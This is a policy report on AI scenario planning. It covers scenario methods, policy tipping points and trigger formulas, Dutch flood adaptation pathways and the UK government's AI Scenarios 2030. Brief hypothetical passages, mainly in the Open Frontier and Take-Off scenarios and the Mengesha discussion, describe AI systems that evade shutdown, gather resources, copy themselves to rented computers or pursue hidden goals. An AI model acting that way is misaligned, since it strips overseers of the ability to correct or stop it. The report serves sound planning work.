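# Scenario research on the AI transition and how it sets thresholds for policy

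## Scenarios, forecasts and policy thresholds

In scenario research on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers write accounts of how the technology could develop and use them to test the plans of governments, companies and international bodies. The methods come largely from military analysts and oil company planners of the 1950s to 1970s. Some researchers now also use scenarios to look for thresholds, meaning stated values or conditions at which a policy should change.

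A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. Planners use it to test decisions and usually give it no probability. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is, and anyone can score it afterwards.

Scenarios and forecasts can inform the same decision. Suppose a labour ministry must decide whether to build a retraining centre in case AI systems take over the country's call centres. The centre would cost 40 million euros. It would save 100 million in benefits and lost wages if mass layoffs come by 2029, and nothing if they do not. If a forecaster puts the chance of mass layoffs at 60 percent, the expected saving is 60 million and the ministry has a reason to build. At 25 percent, the expected saving is less than the cost and the ministry should not build. The threshold is 40 percent, where the expected saving equals the cost.

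Planners working with scenarios would write several accounts of the call centres in 2029. In one, employers replace most of their staff within two years. In another, customer complaints lead employers to keep their staff, who now supervise AI systems. In a third, employers try to rehire the people they dismissed after a long outage at one AI supplier. The ministry then runs a stress test, which checks whether its plan meets its goal in each account, without predicting which one will happen. A centre that teaches new trades suits only the first. A register of call-centre workers' skills has some use in all three, which makes it a robust option, one that performs acceptably in all or most scenarios. If it is worth its cost in every scenario, planners call it no-regret.

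Scenario planning and forecasting overlap in practice. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a 2024 Convergence Analysis essay by Corin Katzke on existential risk (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Few strategies work in every scenario, so someone eventually has to judge which scenarios are likelier, and scenario planning at least shows which questions deserve a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, proposes that governments treat forecasts themselves as scenarios. The report points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

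### Origins at RAND and Shell

Historians usually trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario" to Kahn's colleagues. It was an old Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film. By 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener were defending the method in print; their text, Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events and denies that it is a tool for prediction. That same year Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took part in an exercise Kahn led on the year 2000. Shell then relied on a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead, but its executives had realised that many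 of their commitments ran much longer, as Wilkinson and Kupers recount in *Living in the Futures* (2013). Shell adopted scenarios across the group in 1973, and management writers have credited them ever since with preparing the company for that year's oil crisis. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats much of this as legend. It presents the scenarios as partly a means of persuasion, which Shell used to cultivate governments and promote a favourable picture of oil's future. Readers can reasonably suspect the same of scenarios that AI companies write about AI.

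### Deep uncertainty

Scenario methods are meant for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how the system works. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition. AI meets most of these conditions. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116.

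The ordinary approach to decisions is to predict, then act. An analyst lists the available actions, predicts the outcome of each in every possible state of the world, puts a value on each outcome, weights it by its probability and recommends the action with the highest total. Lempert and colleagues accept that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. But they object that nobody has a sound basis for the probability of a radical invention or a political upheaval decades away, and that experts consistently underestimate how often events will surprise them. The parties to a decision are also not neutral. In climate policy, where the evidence supports a wide range of futures, each side can be expected to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

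The alternative is to monitor and adapt. Planners look for actions that do reasonably well across many futures, choose indicators to watch, and decide in advance how to respond when they change. They can compare actions without probabilities by using regret, the gap between what an action achieves in a given future and what the best available action would have achieved there. If the labour ministry builds its centre and no layoffs come, its regret is the 40 million it spent. If it does nothing and the layoffs come, its regret is 60 million, the net saving it passed up. A ministry that wants to keep its worst regret small therefore builds the centre, however likely or unlikely forecasters think the layoffs are. The decision still involves judgement, because the answer depends on which futures someone chose to include.

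Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments still prepare for AI mostly by ranking risks according to likelihood and impact. They cite Britain's experience with pandemics as a warning that ranking the right kind of disaster highly is not enough. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

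### Families of method

Scenario methods have multiplied so much that Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another scholar's description of the result as "methodological chaos". For work on AI, Convergence Analysis offers a way to organize many of these methods. It starts with strategic parameters, which are features of the world that largely determine which policies would work. Examples include the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) and the difficulty of making such a system safe. A scenario is a combination of particular values for these parameters, often with a story attached.

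The number of scenarios is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. The economist Anton Korinek used one parameter with three values: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. The AI company Anthropic has distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for the difficulty of safety. Combining these two parameters gives nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through one at a time. The combinations matter because parameters interact. If safety turned out to be easy, for example, earlier AGI might be better, even though later AGI may look preferable when one considers timing alone.

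**Two-axis grids** are the most familiar version. In the common method, which Lempert and colleagues take from the former Shell planner Peter Schwartz, a group names the decision it faces, lists the forces that could affect it, and ranks them by importance and by uncertainty. The group picks two forces that rank high on both, called critical uncertainties, and combines the two extremes of each to make four scenarios. It then turns the scenarios into stories and uses them to test its options. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls an early grid at Shell's French company that crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). It produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. Managers found such grids useless until the planners did the harder work of separating what was truly uncertain from what past events had already determined, as heavy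 rain in the upper Ganges basin determines a flood downstream days later.

**Morphological analysis** can handle more parameters. Analysts list the possible states of several factors, combine them, and remove combinations that contradict themselves, such as a single dominant developer in a close race among equals. The number of combinations grows quickly. In a study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis discusses, Hua and Belfield chose four parameters with three values and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They ended up testing the law against each parameter separately, so they missed the interactions. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used software to find four clusters in the answers. Four is a manageable number, but the clusters are based on expert forecasts, so a reader who distrusts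 those forecasts has little reason to trust the clusters as a guide to what is likely.

**Single detailed narratives** give up breadth. According to the Hudson Institute text, having to say what happens next makes a writer face details and dynamics that an abstract treatment would skip, but the resulting scenario may not help with the possibilities it leaves out. Detail also makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. A chain of ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of happening in full.

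In **games**, participants play ministers, company heads or foreign governments, and their choices decide what happens next. A game can expose confusion about who is in charge that a written scenario can easily leave out, but each session follows only one path, and its outcome depends on who takes part.

**Formal models** let Lempert and colleagues generate hundreds to millions of scenarios by computer. They argue that three or four stories give no systematic basis for comparing policies, and that any small set of stories about the long term is bound to be wrong. Their scenarios are built from four ingredients: the actions open to decision-makers, the uncertainties outside their control, the assumed relationships between them, and the measures of success. Analysts then search the results for conditions in which a policy fails. For AI, the assumed relationships are the weak point, because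 experts dispute how capability turns into economic or military effect.

Politics can also narrow the range of scenarios. The UN's climate panel used six models to produce 40 emissions scenarios. Lempert and colleagues observe that none was deeply unpleasant, because they were part of a consensus report. Official AI scenarios face similar pressure.

### From scenarios to thresholds

To decide when to act, planners need signposts as well as scenarios. Signposts are indicators they watch to learn which scenario the world is moving towards. The labour ministry might watch the share of customer calls that AI systems complete without transferring them to a person.

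The ministry also needs to know under what conditions its present policy will fail. Suppose the country's job centres can find work for 500 dismissed call-centre workers a month, and the ministry's goal is that nobody waits longer than half a year. If layoffs stay above 500 a month, the queue will grow until the ministry can no longer meet that goal. A policy's tipping point is the condition at which it stops meeting its goal. Here it depends as much on the job centres' capacity as on what AI does, and the ministry can estimate it without predicting when it will be reached.

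The ministry can adopt 500 layoffs a month as its threshold, or a lower figure if it is cautious. A trigger is a threshold that planners tie in advance to a named action and set early enough for the action to take effect in time. If the retraining centre takes fifteen months to open, a trigger at 500 comes too late. Flood planners designed the method of adaptive pathways for this problem, and they have a formula for how far ahead of the threshold to set the trigger.

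Thresholds for AI policy can measure four different things.

A capability threshold is based on what an AI system can do, such as how well it can carry out cyberattacks. It allows policy to respond early. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so security policy should respond to demonstrated capability. But capability is difficult to measure. Leading tests often saturate within two years, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to be compared, and some models' training data included the answers. Even a sound result does not show whether attackers could use the skill against real defences.

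Computing power is easier to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only an input. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the more robust signals of progress, though they warn that it is necessary but not sufficient for capability. A fixed limit also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

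Thresholds of economic effect, such as job losses or falling wages, measure the problems that support for workers is meant to address, and Sarma and colleagues would tie labour policy to them. But retraining capacity and new benefit systems take years of legislation and administration, so a government that plans to wait for the statistics before offering support needs to build both beforehand.

Incidents, the last of the four, are harms or near misses that have already happened. They are hard to dismiss as speculation and can persuade legislators who are unmoved by test scores. But an incident threshold is crossed only after something has gone wrong, and the number of recorded incidents depends on who is required to report them. An incident threshold is a poor substitute for an earlier one when the first occurrence of a harm could be catastrophic.

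There is disagreement about how tightly a government should bind itself to any of these thresholds. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy dramatically. Their triggers therefore start a reassessment and leave the response open. This is prudent where a test may mislead, but it also lets a government keep reassessing indefinitely without acting.

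An if-then commitment is a promise to take specified measures if a specified capability threshold is reached. Mengesha and colleagues see its advantage as settling who acts and how without having to predict when. They also report that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Disagreement over where a threshold lies can block action just as disagreement over a forecast can. A threshold is also of little use to a state that has not decided who responds. Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect an unreleased model that copied itself to rented computers tonight, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would have to order a shutdown.

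Any scenario work that aims to guide policy should therefore specify a measurable threshold, an action, and someone with authority to act, so a recommendation to keep the labour market under close review is not enough. A plan specifies all three if it requires the labour minister to open the retraining centre, with money parliament has already approved, once layoffs pass 200 a month.

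## How flood planners turn scenarios into thresholds

Dutch water planners began looking for thresholds because their scenarios kept changing. In 2006 the national meteorological institute published a new set of climate scenarios, and officials had to revise regulations and strategic plans based on the old ones. The government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any one set of scenarios.

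In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) began with existing Dutch strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They worked out how much climate change each strategy could absorb before it stopped meeting its objectives, and called that amount an adaptation tipping point. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when each tipping point would be reached. Most studies of climate impacts instead begin with a scenario, work out how far the sea will rise, estimate the damage and then look for a response. Because the tipping points don't depend on the scenarios, new scenarios change only the estimated dates.

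This changed the order of Dutch concerns, because the fresh water supply in the west of the country turned out to be more likely to have problems than the flood defences. Policymakers also found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as how long a strategy would last, which they can compare with a construction schedule more easily than a range of sea levels.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from storm surges. It normally stays open for ships and closes when the water threatens to rise too high. *Impact of high-end sea level rise scenarios on storm surge barriers* (op 't Landt, 2018), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts from the safety standard, which allows the barrier at most a 1 in 30,000 chance of failure per year. It then uses a hydraulic model to calculate water levels and forces at successive sea levels. The barrier reaches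 its technical tipping point when the sea has risen 30 centimetres above its 2000 level. The weak point is the ball joint on which the structure turns, because a high sea outside and a low river inside can put too much force on it.

Planners use the scenarios last, to estimate when a tipping point will arrive. On the path that op 't Landt considers most likely, midway between a moderate and a high emissions scenario, the sea rises 30 centimetres by about 2055. In the thesis's lowest projection, it rises only 31 centimetres by 2100, so the same tipping point would arrive about 45 years later.

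Engineers can also move the tipping point. Four changes, including closing the barrier with less delay and briefly lifting the gates to limit the difference in water level, would let the barrier cope with a sea level rise of 61 centimetres, which would occur in about 2077.

All of this assumes that structural safety is what matters, but a port manager might care more about how often the barrier blocks ships. The barrier now closes about once in 15 years. It would close about three times a year after a one-metre rise in sea level, and about 30 times a year after a metre and a half. If the government chose to replace the barrier once it had to close more than once a year, that would happen around 2075 at the earliest under the standard Dutch scenarios, or around 2060 if high emissions led to rapid melting in Antarctica. *Adaptation Turning Points*, a guide to the method from the Potsdam Institute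 for Climate Impact Research, therefore treats the choice of threshold as a normative question about how much change and risk a society will accept. A society can also respond to a tipping point by changing its objectives.

The sea does not have to be the main cause of failure either. Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Netherlands' Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change*, found that climate change significantly increases Dutch flood risk but economic development increases it more, so a planner who watched only the sea would miss much of the growth in risk.

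### Adaptive pathways

A tipping point marks the end of a policy but does not determine what should replace it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for planning a whole sequence of policies. Planners estimate when the present policy will reach its tipping point, called its sell-by date. They then list the actions that could replace it and estimate when each would fail. The dates can be approximate, for example 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

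Planners then draw the result like a metro map. Each action is a line, a terminal marks its tipping point, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another action. In an invented example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B lasts only about five more years. Action C lasts the century in all scenarios but one, so choosing it is a risk. Planners list each route's costs and side effects in a scorecard, because the most durable action may also be the most expensive or do the most harm to nature.

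Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as no floods and no more than one water shortage every ten years, over the next hundred years. The existing plan would meet this standard for about 30 years, and improvements to it would add about ten. After that, the government would face a choice that rules out other options. It could let the lake rise with the sea, so that surplus water still drained away by gravity. That would require higher dikes, but the extra water would help in a drought. Or it could keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps, but then it could not store more water by raising the lake. A good plan therefore includes actions whose only purpose is to keep a later option open, such as reserving land for a future dike.

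Haasnoot and colleagues offer the sell-by dates in this case as an illustration, based on expert judgement, early model results and an assumption that climate and society change at a steady pace. The Dutch government has nonetheless adopted the approach in its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water. According to the programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level*, the present strategies look adequate until at least 2050.

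### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

The barrier's tipping point can be stated as a single number, but many policies fail only when several things go wrong together, which makes their tipping points hard to find by reasoning alone. Lempert and colleagues generate their many scenarios for a method called robust decision making. Analysts run a proposed policy through all the scenarios, find those in which it does badly, revise the policy and run it again.

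Their test case was sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the interested parties and four value systems for ranking the outcomes. No fixed policy was robust, from staying the course to making a crash effort. They then tried milestone policies, in which governments set an environmental target ten years ahead and adjust their efforts every year to meet it. A rigid milestone still did badly in some futures. The most promising policy added a cost limit, which lets governments ease off if meeting the target becomes too expensive. In effect, this policy has two thresholds, one for environmental damage and one for the cost of preventing it.

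Lempert and colleagues then had the experts imagine surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against those too. It still failed in a few futures. They described choosing not to hedge against these as a bet that policymakers would be making knowingly. They made no recommendations on sustainable development because their model was too simple and no real stakeholders took part.

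The search for failures later became a separate technique called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a policy fails to meet its goals. The scenarios therefore come from testing the policy, whereas in a two-axis grid people choose them before the test.

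The labour ministry from the previous section could use this method. It set its threshold at 500 layoffs a month on the assumption that the job centres could always find 500 posts. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 futures with different numbers of layoffs and vacancies, and 200 of them count as failures because people wait longer than half a year for work. An algorithm then searches for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Failures might cluster where layoffs stay above 600 a month for two years and vacancies fall by more than a tenth. If 180 futures meet both conditions and 150 of those are failures, the conditions capture 75 percent of all failures (their coverage), and 83 percent of the futures that meet them are failures (their density). Stricter conditions would usually raise the density and lower the coverage.

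The ministry now has candidate thresholds and knows to watch vacancies as well as layoffs. But the algorithm can only find failures that the simulation can produce. If the analysts left out the possibility that the job centres' own staff would lose their jobs to AI, the search will not find the failures that would result.

### Setting the trigger

The trigger has to come before the tipping point by the lead time, meaning the time needed to decide on the next action, prepare it and put it into effect. If the quantity being watched changes at a steady rate, the calculation is a subtraction:

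trigger = tipping value − (rate of change × lead time)

The improved Maeslant barrier would fail at 61 centimetres of sea level rise, and planning and building a large coastal defence can take about 30 years. In op 't Landt's projection, the sea rises 31 centimetres between 2055 and 2077, or about 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate it would rise 42 centimetres in 30 years, so the trigger for starting work is 19 centimetres. The sea along the Dutch coast currently rises only 0.19 centimetres a year. A planner who used that rate would set the trigger at 55 centimetres, and if the sea then rose at the projected rate, the barrier would fail in about four years. Planners need to use the rate expected during the lead time, which may be very different from the rate observed so far.

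Some measures of AI capability have grown by repeated doubling. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Going back from the tipping point, the value halves with every doubling time. The lead time contains as many halvings as it contains doubling times, which gives:

trigger = tipping value × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)

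Suppose a rule requires a human to approve each task that an AI system completes. The rule stops working when systems can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, because no reviewer can check that much at once. A replacement takes 24 months to draft, pass and put into effect, so work on it has to start when systems reach a shorter task length, the trigger. If task length doubles every 7 months, it doubles about 3.4 times in 24 months, and the trigger is about 15 hours. If it doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times, and the trigger is 2.5 hours. The table adds a shorter and a longer lead time.

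| Lead time | Trigger if task length doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 36 months | 4.5 hours | 19 minutes |

When the trigger is reached, the rule will still seem to be working well. A minister who proposes replacing it when AI systems can do 2.5-hour tasks will have to explain why a problem with month-long tasks is already urgent.

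If the government misjudges the doubling time, its rule can take effect too late or too early. Suppose it sets the trigger at 15 hours because it expects a doubling every 7 months, but the true figure is 4 months. It then has less than 14 months, and the new rule takes effect 10 months late. If it instead expects 4 months and sets the trigger at 2.5 hours, but the true figure is 7 months, it has 42 months and acts a year and a half too early. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. An early safety rule may burden companies for no benefit, while a late one may leave a dangerous use uncontrolled.

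The lead time also includes measurement. If testers need three months to establish that a system has passed the trigger, the trigger must drop from 15 hours to 11. If their test understates task length by half, the government loses a full doubling time. The lead time is the part of the formula that a government can change most easily. If it cut the lead time to 12 months by drafting the replacement rule in advance, it could wait until 49 hours instead of 15, or 20 hours instead of 2.5, and would know more about the problem when it acted.

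### Breakpoints in university rules

In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) made a first attempt to find where existing AI rules fail. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, on subjects such as assessment, privacy, appeals and procurement, and looked for "breakpoints". A breakpoint is the first level of AI capability at which the documents no longer provide a complete way of handling a case.

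Poudyal wrote 15 scenarios in five groups of three, with each group following one activity through three levels. In augmentation, a person stays in control; in delegation, the AI system carries out a limited task that a person reviews; and in autonomous substitution, the system acts with little review. In one group, a student first uses AI for private help with a lecture, then sends an AI system to attend class, and finally has one represent them in an appeal. Testing every scenario at every university gave 75 cases.

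Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents cover the situation, give someone the authority and criteria to decide, are consistent with each other, include a usable procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. Poudyal did not average the scores, because a clear principle is of little use to a student if nobody has the authority to decide the case. A case fails if even one essential is missing. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before scoring began, which made it harder to adjust them to the results.

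The documents provided a complete route in 16 of the 25 augmentation cases, 4 of the 25 delegation cases and none of the 25 autonomous substitution cases. All four complete routes for delegation came from rules on assessment. Rules on representation and identity failed in all 15 cases, even for private help with a lecture. Poudyal found no case in which current documents directly contradicted each other. The most common fault, found in 50 cases, was that the documents named someone responsible without giving that person adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding.

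The numbers are less certain than the problem they indicate. One researcher wrote the scenarios, scored the cases and audited the scores, with no second scorer. Universities may have internal procedures that the public documents leave out, and staff may improvise sensibly where the documents give no guidance. The strict scoring also makes failure more likely, which Poudyal acknowledges by calling the thresholds conservative.

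These breakpoints are also hard to treat as thresholds because failure at one level of AI use does not imply failure at every higher level. In the assessment group, two of the five universities failed at augmentation, yet four had a complete route at delegation. At least one university therefore had a complete answer for an assignment produced by AI but not for AI-assisted drafting. A sea defence that fails at 60 centimetres will also fail at 90, but a written rule can be vague about a mild use of AI and clear about an extreme one.

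### What flood planning has that AI policy lacks

Poudyal's three levels are ranked but have no unit of measurement, so nobody can calculate how far a university is from its breakpoint or how fast it is approaching it. Flood planners measure sea level in centimetres, and people who disagree about climate policy can still agree on the measurement. AI has no equivalent measure. A time horizon is a number, but it depends on the tasks that testers choose and the success rate they require. Companies can also train their systems to do well on a test, a problem flood planners don't have when they measure sea level.

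Flood planners also have a physical model, so op 't Landt could calculate the load that would break the Maeslant barrier without the barrier having to break. There is no comparable calculation for the length of tasks an AI system must be able to complete before a particular law fails. The figure of 160 hours in the example above is an assumption.

Long records help planners estimate how often a storm surge of a given height will occur and whether the sea is rising faster than before. The record for advanced AI systems covers only a few years, which may be too short to determine whether task length doubles every 4 months or every 7. With a lead time of 24 months, that difference changes the trigger sixfold.

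Flood planners still lack a reliable forecast, despite better data. Climate-ADAPT, a European website on climate adaptation, reports 2023 projections for Rotterdam that range from 26 to 124 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. The port plans for 85 centimetres. Planners can work with such a wide range because they know fairly well how much their defences can withstand, even though they don't know when the sea will reach that level. For most AI policies, both the tipping point and its date are unknown, except where the main limit is an institution's own capacity, as with the job centres.

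## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

The British government has published two sets of scenarios to help its departments plan for AI. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, published the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced it in 2026. The office wants all departments to plan from the same scenarios so that the health and employment departments, for example, do not make conflicting assumptions about AI.

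The office wrote the older set quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the web page for the summit's discussion paper, which the UK government (2023) published in October 2023, lists it as added on 28 April 2025. Departments already had an early version, because a summit paper by the Government Office for Science had outlined a range of scenarios. But parts of the full report were out of date by the time it was added, because each scenario listed turning points for 2025, such as a brief financial crisis after investors pull out of AI, and nearly four months of that year had passed.

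### How the office built the 2023 scenarios

With help from more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government, the office listed 27 uncertainties, including whether AI systems would improve themselves and whether computing power would be scarce. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

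For each critical uncertainty, the office wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome is AI that improves gradually and only responds to people's requests, and the other is an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 32 combinations.

The office then used morphological analysis to reduce the number of combinations. It made 40 comparisons, pairing each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Experts thought, for instance, that weak international cooperation fitted best with unsafe AI. This left 13 combinations, and the experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The office wrote a narrative for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, which brought back some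 of the possibilities between the extremes.

The procedure is easy to follow, but people voting for interesting scenarios may miss the ones in which a policy fails. Researchers can search for those directly using scenario discovery, but they need a computer model of how the policy works, and few AI policies have one.

The office also left out any scenario that was mostly favourable, because it wanted each one to give policymakers problems to solve. In workshops with 32 members of the public in three places, participants preferred AI Disappoints, in which AI improves more slowly than expected. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The office acknowledges that its focus on risks probably influenced such answers.

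### The five scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science published the new set on 15 June 2026. It kept the critical uncertainties largely unchanged but separated labour displacement from adoption, because companies can use AI widely without replacing their workers. There are now six uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The office does not describe a new round of elimination and voting, so the choice of these five scenarios rests mainly on its own judgement, which it checked in workshops and through peer review.

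The table gives the 2026 scores. The most similar 2023 scenario, if there is one, is in brackets with its scores. A high score is not always good. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries have leading models, and a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
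| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers lack computing power and specialised data, and current model designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but people still have to step in occasionally. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 bankrupts many start-ups. Public opposition and legal risk keep adoption low, and job losses mostly affect junior staff who do routine work.

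Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but conflict has disrupted the supply of chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with those that companies keep private. AI is cheap, and Britain depends less on the United States. Criminals and hostile states also have good models, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

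In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People still supervise most tasks because of law, custom and a shortage of computing power. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone complies.

AI reaches the same capability in Transformation Economy, but companies use it mainly to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Two American companies supply the leading systems, so a large share of the profit leaves Britain. Lower consumer spending cancels out almost all the growth AI would otherwise have produced.

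In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems and neglects safety as it races China. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical systems. The economy grows quickly while unemployment rises above recession levels.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair of scenarios because they have the same AI capability but opposite effects on jobs. An employment ministry that tracked only AI test results could not tell which of the two it was in. Departments that want to vary only capability can use the office's three capability levels without the rest of the narratives, or the four trajectories in the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs et al., 2026).

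### What the revision changed

The scores of the two sets are hard to compare because the scales changed. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and its predecessor scored 3, even though the AI in Open Frontier is much more capable. A score of 1 meant gradual improvement on chatbots in the 2023 set, but in the 2026 set it means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The office lowered the score to show that progress slows in this scenario.

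An annex explains the main changes but does not fully match the scenarios. It gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, while the scenario itself has a 3. It also leaves out some changes, such as Transformation Economy's lower capability and security scores.

The most important change was that the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario from the 2023 set, into Take-Off, because both dealt with systems that escape human control. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, independent developers release extremely capable models that anyone can use, while most organisations hesitate to adopt them. It scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. In Take-Off, the leading developers no longer release open-weight models, and adoption is high. No scenario in the 2026 set combines very capable AI with open access, or with low adoption. A ministry might use the set to stress-test a proposal to control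 dangerous AI by licensing the few companies that build the best models. The test would understate the damage if licensing failed, because the only scenario in which many developers have such models is Open Frontier, where capability is lowest.

### Three exercises for a policy

The office recommends three exercises: backcasting, stress testing and considering shocks. The following example, including its figures, was invented for this report to explain them. A benefits agency lets an AI system draft decisions on disability benefits, and a rule requires a trained official to check each draft before it takes effect. The aim is a correct decision within eight weeks. The agency receives 2,000 claims per working day. Its 200 officials can each check 15 drafts a day, or 3,000 in total.

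**Backcasting** means choosing a preferred future and working back to the present. A department can write a new scenario, or it can decide what it wants to achieve within each of the existing five. The second approach suits matters such as AI capability, which Britain can only partly influence. The agency might want every claimant in 2030 to be able to speak to an official who can explain the decision. For that, officials would still need to know in 2029 how to assess a claim without AI. To keep that skill, they would have to decide some claims unaided from 2027, and the agency would have to include the extra staff time in its next budget. The agency controls its training and budget but can only try to influence whether the AI supplier reveals how the system reaches its conclusions.

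**Considering shocks** means asking what would happen if a policy failed unexpectedly, a trend stopped, or something happened that nobody had planned for. Suppose the AI system is unavailable for ten working days, and each official can decide only five claims a day without it. The agency then decides 1,000 claims a day while 2,000 arrive, and ends with a backlog of 10,000. Once the system returns, the agency can decide 1,000 more claims a day than arrive, so it clears the backlog in another ten working days. The rule survives this shock, provided officials can still decide claims without the system.

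In **stress testing**, the department tests the policy against all five scenarios. For each one, it uses the office's worksheet to consider what makes the policy easier or harder to carry out, whether the policy has succeeded by 2030, who benefits and who loses, and what to change now.

The rule works in the Slow Burn scenario. The system still makes mistakes, but officials know enough to find them, and claims stay near 2,000 a day because few people lose their jobs.

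In Open Frontier, anyone, including fraudsters, can use a cheap model to write a convincing application. If claims double to 4,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 each working day. After 120 working days, or about six months, it reaches 120,000, which is eight weeks' work for the officials, and the agency begins to miss its target. Genuine claimants lose most, because they wait behind the fraudulent claims.

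In Augmented Growth, the rule fits how most organisations work, and the number of claims is manageable. But workers who depend on AI gradually lose their skills, so by 2030 officials might approve bad drafts without recognising them as bad. The rule works only if the agency makes sure its officials keep their skills.

In Transformation Economy, both problems occur together. Mass unemployment leads more people to claim, AI makes applying almost effortless, and officials overrule the system less and less. The agency misses its target and makes more mistakes, while tax revenue is falling and hiring is difficult.

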